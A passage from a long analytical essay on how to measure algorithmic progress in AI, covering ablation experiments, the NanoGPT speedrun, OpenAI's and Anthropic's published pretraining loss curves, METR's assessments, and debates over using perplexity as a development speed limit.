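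Ho accepts much of this in the essay for Epoch AI. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both play an important part, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho still defends a rate of several-fold a year for software as a whole, because different methods all support it. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge. Ho estimates from such comparisons that efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year.

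The studies share many of the same models, compute estimates and limitations, so the agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems. The comparison with GPT-3 is better evidence that something other than compute improved a great deal, which Byrnes doesn't deny, but it can't show whether the improvement came from algorithms or data. Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that rise, while gains that depend on ever larger training runs can't easily explain it.

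## Retraining experiments that isolate single ideas

Every new model combines dozens of changes, so published results can't show which ideas produced the residual. To isolate one change, researchers can run an ablation, in which they replace one part of a modern model with its older equivalent and retrain the model. If the data and the rest of the model stay the same, comparing the two versions gives the compute-equivalent gain of that part.

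A single comparison measures the gain at only one scale. To see whether the gain holds at others, researchers train both versions at a range of sizes and plot loss (minus its floor) against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The best results for each version lie close to a straight line. If the two lines are parallel, the old version needs, say, three times the compute to match the new one at every scale, and the idea works like a chip that is three times as fast. If the lines spread apart, the gain grows with compute, which makes the idea a scale-dependent innovation.

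### What a decade of changes is worth in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced its parts one by one. Each time, they retuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

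| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of the older SGD as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

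These gains are modest. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers introducing such changes generally claimed larger gains than later papers that used them only for comparison. They took another estimate from the literature, a gain of at most a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text.

Changing the whole design, from a 2012-era LSTM to the modern Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at the same loss. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period.

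The measured 7.9 is also much less than 21.7, the product of the separate gains. To see why, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the newer parts reverted at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33. Individual training runs gave 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Replacing one modern part with an older one can do extra damage because the older part doesn't fit the rest of the model. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

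An old method can also look worse than it was because nobody has tuned it well. Historical LSTMs used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training so that it doesn't memorize a small data set. Turning dropout off suits large collections of web text, and when Gundlach and colleagues did so, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By their fitted curve, the same improvement from compute alone would take about eight times as much compute. At this scale, that one setting made about as much difference as the whole change of design. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings they didn't find could narrow the gap further, and that searching for them at every scale would be too expensive.

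### Two ideas whose gains depend on compute

Most of the 22,000-fold estimate could still be real if some gains are small in small models and large in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. With C for training compute, they fitted

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

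The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which takes the LSTM roughly 10¹⁶ operations to reach, and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes it roughly 10¹⁸. (The first version of the paper gave gains of 6.3 and 26.) Extrapolating to the compute used for the original Transformer in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. The gain depends on how much compute is used, so none of these figures is its true size.

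The other large scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their previous size for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

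Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wastes by assuming the DeepMind team's equation for loss was correct, without retraining models. By their formula, switching rules improves efficiency by a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, and about 7 at 10²³. An experiment comparing the two rules near 10¹⁹ operations would therefore have found no difference. Because the gain falls and then rises as compute increases, testing at only two scales could suggest the wrong trend.

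### From 8-fold to 3,360-fold

Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues treated some of the gains as constant: a combined factor of 1.33 for the four newer parts and a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, or about 2.7 together. The remaining factor of about 1,260, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small ideas could explain the difference.

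These totals depend on extending lines far beyond the experiments, which took three days on eight older GPUs. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller than estimated, and the lines still matched the results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930, and a revision halved it. The finding that the two scale-dependent ideas supply most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it holds in all these cases.

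The same curves give a rough idea of how much slower algorithmic progress would have been without larger training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes two figures from the first version of the paper: a 21,400-fold gain by 2025 when compute grows as it actually did, and a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Hans Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 instead, which gives a doubling time of 18 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the single step from the LSTM to the Transformer, so the 13-month figure is mostly that one jump averaged over eight years.

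Forethought also argues that the paper may understate how much gains depend on scale. Of two later studies of mixture of experts, one estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with compute. They disagree about its size, but neither supports a constant factor of 2. Other gains shrink with scale. According to another paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training text helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

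### Progress measured against which algorithm?

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how fast algorithms would seem to improve if a developer trained the same design every year, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, and increased the compute about fourfold each time. The compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow 63% a year without any new ideas, because each larger run widens the Transformer's lead. The gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x, given their assumption about mixture of experts.

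Both calculations are correct, but the first counts the growing value of a 2017 invention as new progress in every later year. A chart of efficiency relative to a fixed old method can therefore keep rising even when researchers find nothing new.

Hardware comparisons don't have this problem. Measuring chips against those of 2006 instead of 2016 changes every ratio by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same. For algorithms, the growth rate itself can depend on the starting point, and no historical fact determines whether the LSTM or the Transformer is the right one.

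### Ideas that were supposed to work at every scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier, smaller study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted innovations into those that help at any scale, which they call compute-independent, and those that help mainly at large scale. They then tested some of each in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training every version for 50,000 steps.

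| Change | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|
| *Expected to need scale* | | |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| *Expected to help at any scale* | | |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes simplify attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each piece of text to earlier ones. Both hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. The other changes helped both models, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, which the team took as evidence that progress could continue without more hardware.

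That conclusion is reasonable, but the larger model gained only 1.8-fold, so roughly doubling the model's size cut the gain by half. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and 50,000 steps is short compared with about 600,000 in a full run. A change that mainly speeds up early learning would look better here than in a finished model. Still, the gains from these supposedly independent ideas changed with scale too. Rotary encoding produced gains of 1.87-fold and 1.35-fold here, 1.44-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, and between 1.1-fold and 1.3-fold in an older study.

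In this study, the product of the separate gains is close to the measured gain from combining the ideas. The product is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, while the measured gains are 3.48 and 1.80. Gains may therefore multiply for some sets of ideas and not for others. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model is harder to accept, because the model ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

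Counting operations misses some engineering gains, such as FlashAttention, which rearranges the calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The longest public record of single ideas comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, in the least time. Entrants use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3.6 minutes at the start of 2025 and 86 seconds in March 2026. Every record-setting entry comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

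METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adapting a known technique, accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas imported directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. A METR researcher made these judgments with Claude's help, and other people might classify the ideas differently.

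The deeper ideas include Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters that appeared in the contest's third record. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, an influence that the contest's times don't measure.

Most NanoGPT speedrun records since January 2025 cut the time by less than 2%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from one stretch of the contest, with rough estimated savings of 0.5 to 4 seconds each.

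Then two entries in 2026 cut the record from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 and then to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the second, which was a bigger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only a few times in the data, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain comes from everyday phrases.

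The idea is clever and meets the target. But a small model with a large lookup table probably isn't equivalent to a model that reached the same loss by learning, and a bigger model that has already memorized more of its training text would presumably gain less from the table. Some of the entry's speed also comes from hardware that earlier entrants left unused.

The yearly rate depends on the dates chosen. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, treats the contest as a summary of what people have learned since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency per year. That is close to the rate that the retraining experiments imply for models trained with 10¹⁸ operations. The 31-fold speedup took under two years, or about 6.5-fold a year. The 1.6-fold figure is more sensible for the early records, since METR found that entrants were mostly catching up with published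 research. Counting training time up to October 2026 raises the seven-year average to about 2.4-fold a year, but without the last two entries it would be 1.7-fold.

The list contains only successes, which seriously limits its use as evidence about research in general. A student team took 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). AI agents that Prime Intellect set to work on a version of the contest produced about 10,000 runs. They were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. The official list would show none of this effort, so it can't show how much research a given gain takes. METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI contributions to such contests favour successes, which makes them hard to generalize from.

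### Ideas that help everywhere, and ideas that wait for hardware

The speedrun also provides the best evidence that many smaller ideas help at every scale. Gundlach found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger in the smaller model, and found no idea among the records that depended strongly on scale. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, expects that some of the tricks won't carry over to larger models, but others already have. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun.

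The retraining experiments support the same conclusion. The retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same slope, 0.089 and 0.093, so the four newer parts give almost the same gain at every scale tested. But if the small difference in slope is real and persists, it would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

The combined effect of these smaller ideas is less certain. For 2019 to 2023, the retraining experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, whereas Gundlach infers a 6.8-fold gain from the speedrun. He thinks the difference comes partly from tricks that suit only the contest and partly from useful ideas outside the experiments.

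Multiplying a gain from algorithms by a gain from hardware makes sense for ideas of this kind, but not for the Transformer, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. As the LSTM's compute grows a hundredfold, that advantage rises from 7.9 to 29, an extra factor of 3.7. Neither the Transformer nor more compute would have produced that extra factor alone.

Some ideas therefore become useful only when hardware improves. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts to 1991, but it became important in language models only when developers could spread huge numbers of parameters over many chips. Forethought adds that more compute makes such ideas easier to recognize. At small scale, careful tuning of an old method can hide a new one's advantage, whereas at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. This fits Hanson's suggestion about known algorithms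 that need larger machines.

Hardware and ideas each depend on the other for their value, so this dependence doesn't by itself make them different in kind. The contest between SAT solvers showed that faster chips help some programs more than others. But a chip has one peak speed at a given precision, while the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute.

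## AI companies' internal records of progress

The speedrun and the retraining experiments both used small models, because few people outside the leading AI companies could afford to repeat a commercial training run to see which idea helped. The companies measure the large models they train, but they rarely publish the results. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released curves showing how their models' pretraining loss had changed over the years, and METR published an assessment of how fast research was moving inside Anthropic.

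### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5. It tested the base models, before reinforcement learning and other later training, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of the release, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

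OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the token that came next. This was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability passes 50%.

Pachocki argued that AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that AI only looks from a distance like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each ability. If he is right, AI is an exception among kinds of software, because most of the ideas that matter work by improving a single quantity that developers can measure. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating that pretraining loss still tracks people's impressions of model quality so well, although it measures prediction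 rather than success at tasks.

The curve plots loss against date, though Raschka would have liked to see training compute instead. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a compute-equivalent gain, so the curve still doesn't show how much OpenAI's ideas have improved.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after the release, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits the curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026, a Swedish news report). The rate matters for forecasts,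 since going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the later rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

But the slow line covers two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is about a year if one dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as Epoch AI does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The 2026 rate is about twice the rate before GPT-4, and it is seven times the earlier average only because that average includes this long stall. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is slower than before GPT-4.

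If OpenAI had built up a backlog of ideas, one would expect a stall followed by a rapid fall. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model that arrived around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then made a few larger runs with computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but thinks METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

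More compute can lower the loss without any new idea. GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz describes as an exception because it was larger, reached about 0.876 when GPT-4o was at 0.904. Later models went back to a higher loss, presumably because such a large model was expensive to run. The curve therefore reflects both what OpenAI's researchers knew how to do and which models the company decided to train and sell. But a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that efficiency gains, as opposed to more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

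AI systems may also have sped up the research, though the timing makes this hard to believe for the start of the decline. Outside estimates put the longest training runs at three to four months, so the ideas behind a model that arrived in March 2026 had to be ready by about the end of 2025, and any AI help must have come from that year's systems. OpenAI considers an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, which suggests it doesn't think one has already happened. AI help could easily have mattered more for the later models on the curve, but OpenAI has published nothing that would separate its effect from those of other factors.

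Part of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, so there are fewer tokens and each is harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 900. The average loss is 0.90 over 1,000 tokens but 0.947 over 950 tokens, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerate the stall, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began two years later.

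The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data. Ord also objects to testing on code, because developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, which could lower their loss there without improving their predictions of other text. Ivanov found that the results for open-weight models changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a miscellaneous mix. This makes Ord's second objection less worrying, but it could still apply to OpenAI's models.

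The best available check is Anthropic's loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 and which Kaplan published on December 4 (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measures loss on its own code, so the curves' shapes are comparable but their heights are not. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, the two curves should bend by similar amounts, unless OpenAI was getting much more help from AI. OpenAI's curve bent more sharply after having stalled, which fits gw's explanation better.

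### What a step in loss is worth

Even if a company measures exactly how much faster loss is falling, its models' abilities may not be improving faster by the same amount. When OpenAI released the loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People could extend the curve to predict the next model's loss, but they couldn't tell what that model would be able to do.

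One reason is that loss is an average over many tokens, most of them unimportant. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token program decide whether it works, and a new model raises the probability of each of these ten from 10% to 90% but is no better on the rest. The average loss falls by 10 × ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.022, the same as a year's fall on METR's slower line. The chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to about one in three. The loss would also fall by 0.022 if the model raised the probability of every token by about 2%, for example from 40% to 41%, but nobody would notice the difference. Real improvements lie somewhere between these two cases, and the average loss doesn't show where.

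The value of a step also depends on the floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. Suppose that loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.1), roughly the rate at which it shrank for small Transformers in the retraining experiments. The extra compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would then be

[(0.91 − floor) / (0.76 − floor)]^10

This is a factor of about 6 if the floor is 0, 17 if it is 0.3 and 95 if it is 0.5. The same fall of 0.15 could therefore represent a modest or a very large increase in effective compute. Measurements of chip speed avoid this problem, because going from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹² operations per second is a doubling, as is going from 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁵.

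Later training adds a further difficulty, since it can change ability a lot while the loss stays almost the same. Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, a variant of the ECI that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
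| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses, but their scores rose less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

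These comparisons count against the simplest version of Pachocki's argument, that one can track progress by loss alone. But they don't refute the claim that later training mostly harnesses what a model learned in pretraining. Developers may have needed years to learn how to get the most out of a base model like GPT-4o's, and that knowledge is conceptual progress that a loss curve can't show.

### Why the ECI didn't bend with the loss

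If a base model's loss at least partly reflects its intelligence, a sharp fall in loss should show up in benchmark scores. But neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at the point when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on a better base model and how much on better use of output tokens.

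In a made-up example, scores might rise by 15 points a year in both periods, with better use of output tokens contributing 13 points and better pretraining 2 in the first period, then 6 and 9 in the second. The loss curve would then bend sharply while the benchmark trend stayed straight. METR presents this as a possible explanation in an unfinished research note, which its staff have reviewed less than its reports. Almost any pair of curves would fit this explanation, because nobody has measured the contribution of output tokens separately. Testing old and new models with the same small allowance of output tokens would help, because scores under that limit should have risen faster in 2026 if the explanation is right.

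Ivanov's study of open-weight models roughly estimates how much everything outside pretraining contributes to progress. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, to predict each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. It accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% mentioned earlier. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and tested the models on text from after their training data ended.

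The method has the same weakness as the scaling law that includes a date. When newer models tend to have better base models, the fit can't cleanly separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its base model, and this fit uses only 19 models. Restricting the analysis to a single company's models changes the result more than other choices do, though 52% stays within the error bars. Distillation from stronger closed models can also raise the scores of open-weight models without improving their base models.

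OpenAI's history suggests that pretraining may not contribute a constant share of progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the pretraining loss hardly changed, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from outside pretraining. In 2026 pretraining began contributing again, so extrapolating from either period would have given the wrong share for the other.

### Breaks in the benchmark trend

The ECI does have an earlier break, which coincides with the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for breaks in four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks AI systems can complete in METR's tests, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

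On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Forecasts from the straight lines and the steepening curves may be almost the same over two years but very different over ten.

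WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted with reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in trend. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

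METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, found a later break, in which Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders have little to check this with, because METR published a redacted version and, as the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) complains in *dprkay's Shortform*, was allowed to share almost none of the relevant data. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he says he has no private information. The published version does include a graph of AECI scores, with some models under labels such as "Model 4", and a recent trend of 29 points a year.

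dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph in several ways, including without trend lines, with only public models, and with only the largest models of each period. METR had argued against the idea that there was only a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger family of models. dprkay found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in speed fits the points quite well. The difference between 1.63-fold and twofold may look small, but the explanations differ. A jump from a larger model happens once, whereas an increase in speed continues to add progress every year.

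### Was it AI, or reinforcement learning arriving late?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought treats the doubling as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. He divides the self-improvement loop into three steps. Higher ECI scores mean AI can do more research work, more work means more total research effort, and more effort produces higher ECI scores. In his reading, extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, before any shortage of computing power for experiments held it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck, but that the bottleneck could still appear later.

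nostalgebraist, another LessWrong user, offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments that began that year. The ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but Anthropic's models showed no such change. The speed-up was OpenAI's, and OpenAI's models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic had its own change in late 2025, again a sudden doubling, with a fairly steady pace before and after. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic simply did so later.

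A chart of the frontier can hide a speed-up at a single company. Suppose two companies each improve by 8 points a year. The first doubles its pace and takes the lead, so the frontier now rises by 16 points a year. A year later the second company also doubles its pace. The frontier still rises by 16 points a year, although observers of the second company have seen its progress double. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

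This is a serious alternative to METR's view, and the public scores aren't enough to choose between them. Other evidence complicates it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gained seven points over its predecessor at a similar loss, so Anthropic was benefiting from later training well before the break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore depends on a large increase in the scale of that training. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which reinforcement learning wouldn't cause, though the bend is unclear. Finally, 29 points a year is well above the 16.6 that Epoch AI estimates for the ECI frontier, but a point on AECI may not equal a point on the ECI, and nostalgebraist says Anthropic's pace was already a little higher than OpenAI's before either company's break.

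Davidson replies to sceptics that if AI didn't add much research labour, faster progress must mean that the same research effort produced more progress than before, which also makes a strong self-improvement loop more likely. He gives reinforcement learning as an example of progress becoming easier. This reasoning holds only if compute didn't account for the change, since his loop keeps compute fixed. If developers found a way to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, scores could rise faster for a while without any step in the loop becoming stronger.

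In a later version of the essay, Davidson adds that his conclusions depend on taking METR's report at face value. Anyone outside Anthropic who uses the figure has to do the same. The figure comes from people who saw unpublished evidence, which is a reason to give it weight, but without that evidence outsiders can't check how those people separated the effect of AI's help from the effects of larger models and new training methods.

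### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the curve partly because he wanted companies to use the measure. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss has advantages for this purpose because a company can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, it comes from one fixed procedure, and it has remained useful while models outgrew successive benchmarks.

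He also named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to tests of particular dangers, they leave out advances after pretraining, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, think an outside body could easily solve the first problem by making a shared set of test text.

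Kaplan values loss for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can change the number by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A limit could also push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He would track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no established science of alignment yet. Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how much leaving out reinforcement learning matters. If his result carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

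Larsen and colleagues give an example that illustrates the second objection. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that switched to predicting several tokens at once, or trained on data that happened to raise its loss on the test. A company might do either for good reasons, and its perplexity would no longer measure the same thing as before.

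Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, since a temporary slowdown would be better than no delay. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies weren't allowed to use in full. These methods could leak to others, or allow a very quick catch-up once the limit ended. Until then, they wouldn't show up in the loss curve, because an idea affects the curve only when somebody trains a model with it. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar happened there between 2023 and 2026 without any limit, and the flat part of the curve covers two years in which its researchers were learning a good deal.

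## Trials and expert judgement of conceptual work

Some ideas wouldn't show up in a loss curve even after someone had trained a model with them, because they change what people want from the result. A test of document systems written in 1960 would probably have measured how quickly a clerk could fetch a report by its number. Hypertext would have done little better than a good filing cabinet on that test, because its main advantage is leading readers to documents they hadn't known to ask for. A test's designer has to decide in advance what counts as a good result, and a new concept often changes that.

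Deciding what to measure is also part of research. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A benchmark with a fixed score can't reveal this weakness, because its designer has already chosen the measure.

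Researchers can time people as they do conceptual work or ask experts how good the work is. More data doesn't remove the need for judgement. METR saw far more evidence than outsiders did when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

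Brooks and Luu disagreed about how much tools help programmers, but neither timed programmers using them. METR did between February and June 2025. It asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This kept the developers from saving AI for the tasks where it helped most.

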